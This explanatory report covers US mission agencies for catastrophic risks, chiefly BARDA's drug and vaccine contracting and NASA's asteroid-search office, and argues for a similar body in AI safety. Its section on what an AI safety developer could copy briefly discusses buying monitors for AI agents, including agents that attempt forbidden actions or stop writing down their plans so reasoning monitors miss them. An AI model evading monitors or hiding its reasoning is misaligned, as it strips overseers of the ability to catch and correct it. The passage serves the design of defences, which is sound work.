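# Mission agencies for catastrophic risks and the case for one in AI safety

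## What is a mission agency, and how does it differ from a grant-maker or an evaluator?

A mission agency is a public body responsible for achieving a practical outcome, with its own budget to develop, buy or deploy what is needed. The United States has several that deal with rare and very large disasters. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, pays companies to turn promising drugs, vaccines and tests into approved products for use against pandemics and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) looks for asteroids and comets that might hit Earth, warns of them and funds work on deflecting them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), in the Department of Defense, develops ways to counter weapons of mass destruction and supports the military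 commands that would face them. For advanced AI, governments have relied mainly on AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which study and test AI systems for serious risks.

Whether AI safety needs a body more like BARDA depends partly on what counts as a mission agency, and definitions vary. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) apply "mission-oriented" to public research programs that pursue specific objectives in support of government goals, from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to farm research and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The National Academies, in a review of federal support for small-business research, use "mission" agencies for bodies that wanted, among other things, a wider choice of suppliers for their own purchases. The second,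 narrower sense is more useful here because a definition that includes all of NIH does not distinguish BARDA from a grant-maker.

### Four features

In the narrow sense, a mission agency has a named outcome to achieve, its own budget, the authority to specify what it needs and buy it, and responsibility for how the result is used.

The outcome has to be specific enough that an outsider could tell if the agency had failed. Nearly every agency has a mission statement, but most are not that specific. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a statutory mission, reproduced in the National Academies' *Agency Missions*, that includes the words "to secure the national defense", and nobody could sensibly hold a funder of university science to that. "An approved smallpox treatment in the national stockpile" is specific enough, because an outsider could check whether the treatment is there.

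Because the agency has its own budget, it can act on its judgment without first persuading another body to pay. The budget's stability matters more than its size. Foray and his co-authors identify unstable goals and funding as a crucial weakness of US energy research, because private firms hold back their own investment when they expect the public commitment to be short-lived.

An agency with the authority to specify and buy can write down what a product must do and pay someone to make it. Foray and colleagues report a comparison of six public purchases, which concluded that buying works better when the government describes the performance it wants and leaves the technical design open. But a buyer can only write a good performance requirement if it understands both the technology and the conditions of use, so the legal authority achieves little without expert staff.

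People most often overlook a mission agency's responsibility for use. In the Manhattan and Apollo programs, and in almost all defense research on weapon systems, the agency that paid for the technology also used it. In farm research, the users are outside the agency, mainly farmers and the industries around them, so a funder can produce an excellent result that nobody adopts. Most of the problems for which people now want a "new Apollo" need many private parties to decide to deploy the technology, which is one reason Foray and his co-authors think Apollo is the wrong model for those problems.

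### One risk and five public bodies

To see how a mission agency differs from other public bodies, suppose that a mould lives harmlessly in the air ducts of large buildings, but about once a century produces a strain whose spores kill people. Nobody yet has a filter that stops the spores.

A research grant-maker would invite proposals from biologists and fund the best of them. The research might reveal a great deal about why the deadly strain appears, but no grantee would be responsible for producing a filter. The National Science Foundation (NSF) works in roughly this way. *Agency Mission*, an archived NSF description, lists limited-term grants as the agency's main tool. At the time, NSF made about 11,000 new awards a year, for the research that merit review judged most promising. NIH has a more practical purpose. Members of Congress and disease lobbies have pressed it to fund research aimed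 narrowly at particular illnesses, while many biomedical scientists argue that cures depend on first understanding the body. NIH pays for both, though the scientists who run it have traditionally favored research into how the body works.

A regulator would order building owners to inspect their ducts and would penalize those who refused. It might also decide which filters could be sold, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines, but its orders could not produce a filter that nobody had invented. A standards body would publish an agreed method for counting spores and define what a filter must stop to earn a given grade, usually leaving regulators or customers to require that grade. An evaluator would measure the spores in the buildings, test the filters on the market and report the results. Those results could be the most valuable information anyone had, but the buildings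 would remain just as dangerous unless somebody else acted.

A mission agency would begin with an outcome, such as getting working filters to every hospital within a week of the first death. It would write the performance requirement, pay several firms to develop competing designs, fund the trials, buy millions of units, store them and rehearse the delivery. If the strain then appeared and the filters stayed in the warehouse, the head of the agency would have to explain why to the legislature.

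The mission agency would still need the other four bodies. It would use the grant-maker's biology research and the evaluator's measurements, and its filters would have to satisfy the regulator. Congress wrote this dependence into BARDA's statute, which requires the health department to connect developers with officials who can advise them on FDA requirements.

Real institutions also mix the types. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sets technical goals and funds people to reach them, but the armed services usually buy and use the results. *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2023) contrasts DARPA's reputation for new, discontinuous technologies with a view of NSF and NIH as more cautious and incremental. A grant-maker can also adopt some features of a mission agency. *Increasing the Value of Federal Investigator-Initiated Research through Agency Impact Goals*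 (Thakur, 2025) proposes that each NIH institute and each NSF directorate adopt a goal tied to its practical impact. This would give them named outcomes, but someone would still have to buy the product and get it into use.

### Why the market leaves a gap

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. Deflecting an asteroid is one of the purest examples, because it protects everyone on the threatened continent equally, whoever pays. Each potential customer therefore has reason to wait for another to pay first.

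A pill is an ordinary private good, since a company can refuse to hand it over without payment, but a pill against a rare disaster has no steady private buyer. The Institute for Progress' *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022) gives smallpox as an example. The disease no longer circulates, so no patients need treatment, but samples remain in American and Russian freezers, and the virus kills about a third of those it infects. BARDA led the advanced development of two smallpox antivirals and a vaccine through FDA approval, and all three went into the national stockpile. The piece is advocacy, but a smallpox drug would have few, if any, commercial customers in an ordinary year.

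A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop, the outbreak it treats has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, and the company would earn $2 billion if it occurred. Expected revenue is then $20 million a year. A firm that discounts future income at 10 percent a year would value that revenue at $200 million if it continued forever, and at less in practice because patents expire. The firm would sensibly decline to develop the drug, since it would expect to lose at least $300 million. If the drug would also prevent $100 billion of harm in an outbreak, its expected benefit to society is $1 billion a year, worth $10 billion at the same discount rate, or twenty times the development cost.

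The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists four causes of such gaps in a 2026 essay:

- Benefits reach people who never buy the product.
- Imitators compete away the returns on anything easy to copy.
- A few large buyers, usually governments, can push the price below what would repay the invention.
- Political and social pressure holds prices down, above all in a crisis.

According to the essay, the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. The essay's author directs a group that designs purchase commitments, so readers may want to discount the exact ratio. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the value would still be far above the price.

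All of this supports public money, but not necessarily an agency. A government could answer the same market failure with research grants, or with rules that make private parties buy protection. Foray and colleagues suggest, as a general guideline, that public funding suits projects where the expected value to society is high and firms' willingness to invest at that stage is low. Both NIH grants and BARDA contracts can meet that guideline. The case for an agency depends on the lack of other buyers. Where the government is the only plausible customer, somebody inside it has to decide what to buy, how much and by when, and a panel that ranks research proposals does not make those decisions. The case is weaker where ordinary commercial demand exists, since a public purchaser may pay for work that firms would have done anyway.

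### How the money reaches the agency

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorization creates or continues a program and may state how much money Congress could later provide. An appropriation provides the money. The Congressional Budget Office explains that the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated" means a later act must still provide the funds.

BARDA's funding can apparently exceed the amount authorized in law. The agency's legal basis is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which also gave the health department the lead in public health emergencies, according to *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) by BARDA's parent office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* section authorizes $611.7 million for BARDA's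 development fund in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, but the Institute for Progress put the money available for advanced research and development in fiscal 2022 at $745 million.

Many provisions of the 2006 law expired in September 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025), Congress extended several of them only until September 2025, and *Twenty years of PAHPA* (Reiling, 2026) still described the authorization as lapsed in March 2026. Such a lapse does not close an agency, because an appropriation alone can authorize a program to operate. But it leaves the agency without a current statement from Congress of what it should do and on what scale.

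Appropriations also differ in how long they last. A budget glossary from the US Geological Survey sorts them into one-year, multiple-year and no-year money. An agency must "obligate" one-year and multiple-year funds before their period ends, by entering a legally binding commitment such as a contract, or they expire. The authorization for BARDA's fund specifies no-year money, "available until expended". This is an advantage for a product that takes most of a decade to develop, though Congress can still cancel unused funds or decline to add more.

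### Grants, contracts and the stage they pay for

Under the U.S. Code's *Using procurement contracts* section and the two that follow it, a federal agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own benefit or use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does expect to be. These categories roughly parallel the difference between a mission agency and a grant-maker, although many agencies, including BARDA, may use all three.

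BARDA's statute defines other transaction agreements only as transactions other than the three just described. Halchin (2011), in *Other Transaction (OT) Authority*, found no general definition in statute or regulation, and noted that only agencies specifically authorized to use them may do so. The agreements are binding and cover research or prototypes, and sometimes the production that follows. They are exempt from many of the usual rules on soliciting bids, competition and pricing.

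The Department of Defense values these agreements for their flexibility and the access they give to commercial technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also notes that the same exemptions remove safeguards for transparency, accountability and competition, and make it less clear where a losing bidder can protest. Critics add that officials often give the agreements to large traditional contractors anyway. The department's use of them still grew, from 496 actions in fiscal 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal 2022.

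Much of BARDA's money goes to advanced development, the costly stage between a promising laboratory result and a usable, approved product. For medical products, the U.S. Code defines this as work that comes mainly after basic research and preclinical development and relates to making the product on a commercial scale in a form that satisfies the FDA. It includes testing for approval, designing the animal models for that testing, and lengthening shelf life, which is important for a drug that may be stored for years.

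Economists also divide funding by what triggers the payment. Push funding pays for research effort whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding is promised in advance but paid only for a verified result. A prize is one example. Another is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy or subsidize a product that meets a stated specification. This division is separate from the legal one. For example, a contract that covers a firm's research costs is push funding, even though the government ordered the work. Milestone payments, which BARDA may use, fall between push and pull because the firm receives each sum only after reaching an agreed step.

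### How fully the agencies fit

BARDA, the PDCO and DTRA have the four features in different degrees, and arguably none of them holds all four alone. BARDA has money and wide buying powers, but an interagency group decides which medical products the country needs. According to Johnson's *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Brief* (2016), the PDCO's task was to lead efforts to detect possible impacts, assess their effects and develop strategies to mitigate them. The office funds telescopes and deflection tests, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency plans for the consequences of an impact on American communities, as JPL's *NASA Office to Coordinate Asteroid Detection, Hazard Mitigation* explains.

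DTRA is closest to the people who use its work, because it both funds research and responds directly to operational requests from military commands, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency* page. The AI safety institutes approach the problem as evaluators. They have a subject, staff and some money, but they most clearly lack responsibility for buying defenses and making sure somebody uses them.

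## How does BARDA turn public money into drugs and vaccines?

BARDA has separate funds for developing products and for buying them. The advanced research and development fund pays for trials and manufacturing work, while Project BioShield pays for the last stage of development and then for purchases. A company usually receives money from the two funds in that order, after other parts of the government have decided they want its product.

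### The path of a smallpox drug

Suppose a small company has a promising new pill against smallpox. The government already stocks one, TPOXX, but BARDA wants a second-generation treatment in case the virus becomes resistant, and for groups of patients who need a different drug.

The process starts when the Department of Homeland Security issues a "material threat determination", a formal finding that a particular agent could do enough harm to affect national security. Project BioShield covers only threats with such a finding. ASPR, BARDA's parent office, counts 17 of them in its fiscal 2027 budget request, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*, including smallpox, anthrax, plague and Ebola, as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

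ASPR then sets a requirement for the types of product and number of doses the country needs against smallpox. It does so with the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, a group drawn from the health agencies and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Agriculture. Meanwhile NIH pays for most of the early science. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) includes NIH work on small molecules that attack poxviruses by a different mechanism from the approved drugs. The company's pill could well have started in such research.

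To apply for BARDA's money, the company answers a broad agency announcement, a standing invitation that BARDA has kept open in various forms since 2008. The current version, BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026), runs until September 2028. The company can first call the official responsible for smallpox antivirals, who can warn it if BARDA doesn't need the product. It then sends a short summary, with evidence of how mature the pill is on a numbered scale of "technology readiness levels". BARDA promises an answer within 120 days. If it is favorable, the company writes a full proposal and waits up to another 120 days, so the two reviews alone can take eight months. The Institute for Progress, among others, wants BARDA to make deals faster.

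The proposal includes a target product profile, which describes what the finished drug should do, for whom and at what dose. According to BARDA's guidance for applicants, an expert panel judges relevance to the program first, technical merit second and the company's capabilities third. An excellent antiviral would therefore fail on the first criterion if it treated a disease that isn't among the threats BARDA prepares for.

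### A contract with exits

For any project longer than a year, BARDA requires the company to divide the work into segments, each ending in a "go/no-go" milestone. The contract commits the government only to a base period. Later segments are options that the government alone can choose to exercise. BARDA usually reimburses the company's costs but expects it to bear a share. A company that reaches a milestone becomes eligible for the next stage of funding, whether or not it also receives a milestone payment.

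A hypothetical example shows how much the exits can save. Suppose the smallpox pill needs $20 million for animal studies, $60 million for human safety trials, and $120 million for full-scale manufacturing and the FDA application, with an even chance of passing the milestone after each of the first two stages. A contract that committed all the money at the start would cost $200 million whatever happened. With exits, BARDA always spends the first $20 million, but it spends the $60 million only half the time and the $120 million a quarter of the time. Its expected cost is 20 + 30 + 30, or $80 million. The saving depends on BARDA's ability to recognize when a milestone has gone badly and its willingness to stop.

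That ability comes from BARDA's staff. Its strategic plan (BARDA, 2022) describes employees with decades of industry experience who advise companies on drug development and manage their contracts. BARDA also gives its contractors access to a network of animal laboratories and to flexible manufacturing facilities, either of which a small firm could hardly build for one product.

The broad agency announcement doesn't cover purchases, so BARDA makes them through Project BioShield, which can commit to buying a countermeasure long before the FDA approves it. ASPR calls these purchases a "market guarantee". The law also allows the stockpile to hold an unapproved product if the FDA could authorize its use in an emergency.

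Full approval is still the aim, and for smallpox it has to rest largely on animal studies because there are no patients to treat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tests candidate products in its laboratory, one of only two in the world authorized to work with the live virus. The FDA approved the first smallpox treatment in 2018, and ASPR counted nine approvals of BARDA-supported products that year.

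After approval, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, can take over the purchases and pay for them from its own annual budget. TPOXX capsules were partway through this handover in July 2026, and ASPR estimates that replacing expired capsules will cost about $72 million a year from fiscal 2027. The stockpile's budget has not kept up with the products that BARDA sends it, and ASPR warns that some without commercial customers "may be lost", along with the money spent on developing them.

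### Why there are two funds

Congress built the purchasing half first. After the anthrax attacks of September and October 2001, it wanted companies to make products that had no ordinary customers, so the Project BioShield Act of 2004 promised them the government as a customer. *Anthrax*, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, puts the reserve for these purchases at $5.6 billion, available through fiscal 2013. Because Congress had set the money aside for ten years, companies had less reason to fear losing their buyer halfway through development. The government could sign a purchase contract up to eight years before it expected the FDA to license the product.

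This was almost pure pull funding, so companies had to pay for trials, manufacturing work and any unexpected costs until they delivered usable doses. NIH had some money for earlier development, but no agency was responsible for getting a product through the expensive stages between early development and delivery.

A large drug company could have paid for that stretch with its other sales, but it had more profitable things to do. A small biotechnology company might need the contract badly enough to sign it without being able to finance the work that followed. The first BioShield contract went to a small company like this.

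### VaxGen

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, in 2001, but its schedule of six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year was unpopular. Defense researchers had worked since the late 1980s on a replacement that used recombinant protective antigen, a single purified protein from the anthrax bacterium, and their animal studies suggested that it would need fewer doses. In 2002 and 2003, NIH's infectious disease institute hired two companies, VaxGen and Avecia, to develop a version that would need at most three doses.

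VaxGen was a small company in Brisbane, California. In November 2004, well before it was due to finish the NIH development work, the health department gave it an $877.5 million contract to deliver 75 million doses to the stockpile, at $11.70 a dose. The first 25 million were due within two years.

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) is the fullest account of what went wrong. VaxGen had not yet solved basic problems such as keeping the vaccine stable in storage and making it in bulk. Health officials told GAO they had felt pressure to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. They had also been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, but GAO found that this figure was a subjective impression and that no one had objectively assessed the product's maturity to support it. Industry experts told GAO the delivery terms would have been unrealistic even for a large manufacturer.

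VaxGen's managers signed the contract knowing that their chances of success were limited. The company lacked in-house experts on vaccine stability and formulation, lost key staff during the work, and had few ways to raise money if regulators asked for more tests.

Then regulators did ask for more. When the parties signed the contract, nobody, including the FDA, knew what data the agency would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. The FDA settled this in later guidance. The health department also changed its plans for using the vaccine. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *VaxGen asks HHS for compensation after the agency modifies testing requirements*, a company vice president said that VaxGen understood the reason for the extra testing but wanted fair treatment. The government would still pay VaxGen nothing until the company delivered the vaccine. VaxGen also complained that the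 government's purchase of BioThrax as a stopgap had raised the standard for its own product, though it had an obvious interest in explaining its failure this way.

VaxGen postponed delivery several times. The department gave the company until December 18, 2006 to begin a Phase 2 trial, the middle stage of human testing, and canceled the contract when VaxGen missed the date. Government Executive's *Lawmakers concerned over slow pace of anthrax vaccine acquisition* (2007) reports that the department started again in 2007 with a notice about 25 million doses, a third of the original order. By October 2007 the department had not asked for bids, and GAO found that the agencies involved had made no formal attempt to learn from the failure.

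Because the government paid only on delivery, taxpayers did not spend $877.5 million on a vaccine that never arrived. But the country lost years, and biotechnology firms told GAO that they now doubted whether the government could say clearly what it wanted. A purchase commitment only works if suppliers believe the specification won't change, so these doubts can do harm even after the contract that caused them has ended.

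### What the 2006 law changed

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in the same month as the cancellation, so the law can't have been a reaction to it. But the weakness was visible earlier. In May 2006, GAO told Congress that the anthrax strategy was very aggressive and that problems with this first contract might affect how the whole industry responded to the government.

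The act created BARDA and gave the health department new powers over advanced development as well as purchasing. A company in VaxGen's position could now receive public money for its stability studies and manufacturing trials, with a decision point after each, before the government ordered 75 million doses. In 2013 another law allowed Project BioShield money to support development too. BARDA now also requires applicants to provide evidence of their product's maturity. This fills another gap that GAO had found, because officials no longer have to rely on a general feeling of confidence.

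The law left officials to solve the other half of the VaxGen problem. GAO's main advice on future purchases was that the department should state how it would use a product, and every critical requirement, before signing a contract. No funding mechanism guarantees that officials will do this. FDA guidance can still change during a decade-long project, but a staged contract at least gives both sides a chance to renegotiate before the company runs out of money.

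ASPR reports that BARDA has put BioShield money into 39 products since 2007. It isn't clear how many the companies have delivered. The text of the fiscal 2027 request gives 27, either in the stockpile or in reserves that the manufacturers hold, while a performance table in the same document gives 34. Even the lower figure is 69 percent, but BioShield should have a higher success rate than drug development in general because it usually takes on products that have already made it through BARDA's earlier stages.

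### What 110 approvals prove

BARDA prefers to measure its results by the number of FDA approvals, licenses and clearances for products it has supported. The total was 42 in 2018, 62 in May 2022, 86 in January 2024 and 110 in March 2026. In fiscal 2025, BARDA counted ten new ones, against a target of four.

The count is evidence that the money produces finished products, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the country is ready for an attack or a pandemic.

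Counting authorizations gives very different products equal weight. The 85th went to a machine that counts white blood cells from a drop of blood in about two minutes, which could be useful after a radiation accident but isn't equivalent to a new vaccine. Some authorizations extend the use of an existing product, such as a burn treatment that the FDA newly approved for children. And because the count includes everything that BARDA "supported", it doesn't show which products would have reached the market without its help. A fairer test of the program would also include its failures and costs.

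A second approval against a well-covered threat raises the total number of approvals as much as a first approval against an uncovered one. BARDA's stated aim is to have at least one countermeasure for every material threat, but in its 2027 request ASPR still singles out threats that have none. For example, every licensed product against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg, works against only one species, Ebola Zaire. In July 2026, during an outbreak of the related Bundibugyo virus, BARDA was planning to begin developing candidates against it as needed.

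The number of approvals also doesn't show whether the stockpile's products are usable and ready to deliver. In 2007 the stockpile held about 10 million doses of BioThrax, and GAO warned that more than $100 million worth a year could expire unused. It suggested passing older doses to the military, which vaccinates its troops routinely. Officials had told the CDC to keep three expired lots for an emergency, although FDA rules prohibited their use. The stockpile now has better inventory controls, and a program that tests old products can extend their shelf lives. But in 2025 it discontinued its "12-hour push packages", the ready-packed supplies kept for rapid delivery.

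Actual use is better evidence. ASPR counts two vaccines and six treatments funded by BioShield that have been used in recent emergencies, including smallpox products used against mpox, a related disease. The largest test of BARDA's methods, though, was COVID-19, caused by a virus that was not on any threat list in 2019.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the American program to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. BARDA supplied much of the program's portfolio and technical knowledge, and the Department of Defense helped carry out the investments. Within a month after the virus's genetic sequence was released in January 2020, BARDA was using agreements with existing partners and paying for the work from its ordinary budget. Emergency money followed in March.

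BARDA paid for the advanced development of five vaccine candidates. The government signed an advance purchase agreement for a sixth, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Three of the six received emergency authorization within 12 months of the emergency money arriving. Pfizer could pay for its own trials and had factories. The same kind of promise to buy had failed with VaxGen, which had neither the money nor the expertise to make use of it.

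The program saved time mostly by doing steps in parallel that companies normally do in sequence. Manufacturers scaled up production while the trials were still running, at the risk of having to throw the doses away. BARDA also bought needles and syringes and paid to expand the factories that fill vials. Its in-house staff helped the companies with trials, manufacturing and regulatory work. By the end of 2021, staff and outside experts had also sorted through 4,569 submissions from developers and held 688 meetings with them.

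It is harder to settle how much credit BARDA deserves. Its earlier spending on a Zika vaccine had helped develop the mRNA technology, and it had also invested in two of the other vaccine platforms. BARDA attributes the speed to 15 years of its preparedness work. Institute for Progress writers, who want a bigger budget for BARDA, instead credit 15 years of earlier research on coronavirus vaccines. Both probably mattered, but neither account can show how fast the companies would have moved with money alone. There is less to argue about on cost, since the Institute put the program at $18 billion by early 2022, against pandemic losses in the trillions.

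### Why six candidates, and which six

Nobody knew in spring 2020 which vaccine would work. Suppose that each of six candidates had a 20 percent chance, and that their fates were independent. All six fail with probability 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 0.74.

If each vaccine candidate has an independent one-in-five chance of success, funding six gives about a three-in-four chance that at least one works. Each added candidate helps less than the one before, with the first contributing 20 percentage points and the sixth only about 6.6. If carrying the sixth through to mass production costs $2 billion, funding it is worthwhile when a successful vaccine is worth more than about $30.5 billion. That is an easy decision in a pandemic that costs trillions, but the same spending on an ordinary drug would usually be a terrible investment.

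The weak point in this calculation is independence. Candidates often rest on the same scientific idea, and if the idea is wrong they all fail together. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being sound, and a candidate built on a sound idea succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each candidate still has a 20 percent chance overall. But if all six share one idea, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^6), or about 48 percent. Spreading the same six candidates over several independent ideas recovers most of the loss:

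| How the six candidates are spread | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Six on one idea | 48% |
| Three on each of two ideas | 63% |
| Two on each of three ideas | 69% |
| One on each of six ideas | 74% |

The expected number of successes is 1.2 in every row, and only the risk of ending up with none changes. Even a hundred candidates based on a single idea would leave that risk at 50 percent.

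Operation Warp Speed's vaccines used mRNA, harmless carrier viruses or proteins grown in cells, so a manufacturing problem with one method need not have affected the others. But they all trained the immune system on the same target, the virus's spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, the portfolio would have looked a lot like the top row of the table.

### What an AI safety developer could copy

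A public body might want a monitor for AI agents, meaning software that watches an agent and stops it when it tries something outside its task. Following BARDA's example, the body would first write down what share of forbidden actions the monitor must catch, how many false alarms are tolerable, what it may cost to run, whether it must still work against an agent that has information about it, and where it would be used. VaxGen spent two years trying to meet an unfinished specification, and a software company could waste its time in the same way.

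The body would pay in stages. A first contract might cover a prototype, and a second would follow only if testers outside the company failed to get past it. The body might fund some monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and others that look only at its actions, since the first group could all fail together if agents stopped writing down their plans.

All of this requires technical staff who can manage contracts. They have to be able to tell whether a good test result means that the monitor works or that the test was easy, and they have to be willing to end a project that has gone wrong. They would need to understand AI systems about as well as the companies they were paying. BARDA similarly hires people who have developed drugs.

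Finally, a buyer would have to commit in advance. A government department that runs AI agents on its own networks could promise to license any monitor that met the requirement, and set aside the money when it made the promise. Companies would then know what they were working toward, and the staged contracts would keep the smaller ones in business long enough to meet the requirement.

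## How does NASA's planetary defense office find and deflect asteroids?

NASA's PDCO mostly pays for a continuing search for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, whereas BARDA mostly pays for products that are stockpiled. PDCO has funded one deflection test, but it has no spacecraft ready to deflect an object.

### Who does the work

NASA set up its planetary defense office in January 2016, after auditors found one manager running a loose collection of research projects. The office is part of the Planetary Science Division in the science directorate. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, and part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). That is too few people to operate telescopes,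 so the office pays others to do nearly all the work.

The universities of Arizona and Hawaii run the main search telescopes with NASA funding. Hawaii's ATLAS system, for example, has four telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa that scan the whole dark sky every 24 hours. Observers worldwide send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory hosts and NASA fully funds. The center identifies new objects and computes a first orbit. A team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology operates for NASA, then refines the orbit and uses software called Sentry to check for possible impacts over the next century. Another NASA team models the damage an impact would do.

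NASA awards planetary defense research money through an annual competition, as grants, cooperative agreements and transfers between agencies. So the office pursues a mission agency's goal partly with a grant-maker's tools, which don't fully suit it. Officials at Arizona's Catalina Sky Survey told the NASA Office of Inspector General that many of their few staff may retire soon, and that their grants aren't structured to pay for training successors on the job. This is a bigger problem for a search that has to continue every night than for a research project that ends after three years.

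### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On December 27, 2024, an ATLAS telescope in Chile photographed an unknown moving object. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about three hours the Minor Planet Center had four measurements of the object's position, which it posted on a public page for objects that need confirmation. Telescopes in Arizona, Japan and Australia measured it over the next 12 hours, and the Catalina team found it in images from the day before. By that evening the object had been named 2024 YR4. Sentry and two European systems then found that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

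Astronomers often find that a new asteroid has a small chance of hitting Earth, and that chance usually disappears within days, but for this asteroid it grew. When the chance reaches 1 percent for an object more than 10 meters across, NASA policy requires the PDCO to prepare messages that NASA's leaders send to the White House, Congress and other agencies. NASA also coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of space agencies, observatories and astronomers. On January 29, 2025, IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) put the chance at 1.3 percent and listed the regions at risk, including northern South America and Africa.

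The notice went to the United Nations' space office, to be passed on to member states, and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, chaired by the European Space Agency (ESA), where space agencies work out what response to recommend. Nobody had used the formal process before. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) describes a meeting of American agencies at which NASA had to explain the situation to officials who were only weeks into a new administration. IAWN decided to send another formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 percent, according to its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025).

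The chance of impact kept rising as the measurements improved, which ESA (2025) described as expected. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometers long, with every point equally likely, and that Earth, about 12,700 kilometers wide, is on that line. The chance of impact is 12,700 divided by 1,000,000, or about 1.3 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. If further measurements shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero. In real calculations, some points are more likely than others, so the chance falls in several steps.

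The estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth fell to almost zero in less than a week. A full moon had stopped observations from February 9 to 15, and by then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could measure it. Observers shared their schedules through IAWN so they could check each other's measurements without duplicating work. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the chance as 3.1 percent on February 18, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It was 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent after another night of observations. On February 24, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent.

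The asteroid still had a chance of hitting the Moon, where the impact might endanger satellites and astronauts. That chance had reached 4.3 percent by June 2025, according to *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026). Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for a better estimate, but two of them obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. At that point the asteroid reflected about as much light as an almond at the distance of the Moon (NASA, 2026). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) estimates that the asteroid will miss the Moon by 22,900 kilometers, give or take 800, and rules out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

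The episode is good evidence that the warning process works, but weaker evidence that the search does, because telescopes still miss objects of this size until very late. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid at least 60 meters wide, on the day it flew past Earth inside the Moon's orbit. They found another, 2020 LD, only after it had passed.

### The 140-meter mandate

The planetary defense office's main target dates from 2005, when Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that 2024 YR4 is about 61 meters across. That is too small to count toward the target.

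NASA missed the deadline. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that the agency had found an estimated 45 percent by April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014. The percentage is an estimate because NASA infers the total number of objects from what it finds in part of the sky. At the average pace between those dates, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. But the pace has been slowing, with surveys finding nearly 500 new objects of this size in 2014 and only about 400 in 2024.

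NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to close the gap. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight, but they glow in the infrared because the Sun warms them. The telescope will also be able to search closer to the Sun in the sky, where glare hides asteroids from observers on the ground.

Infrared measurements also give a better estimate of size than visible-light measurements, because an asteroid's brightness in visible light depends on both its area and how reflective it is. From the same distance, a 140-meter-wide asteroid that reflects 5 percent of sunlight looks as bright as a 70-meter-wide one that reflects 20 percent. If both have the same density and speed, the larger one has eight times the mass and would hit with eight times the energy.

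NASA requires NEO Surveyor to find at least two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years, and aims for 90 percent within 12 years. In mid-2025 NASA was committed to a launch no later than June 2028 and hoped to be ready by fall 2027. If NEO Surveyor launches in June 2028 and needs all 12 years, it will reach the 90 percent goal in 2040, twenty years after Congress's deadline.

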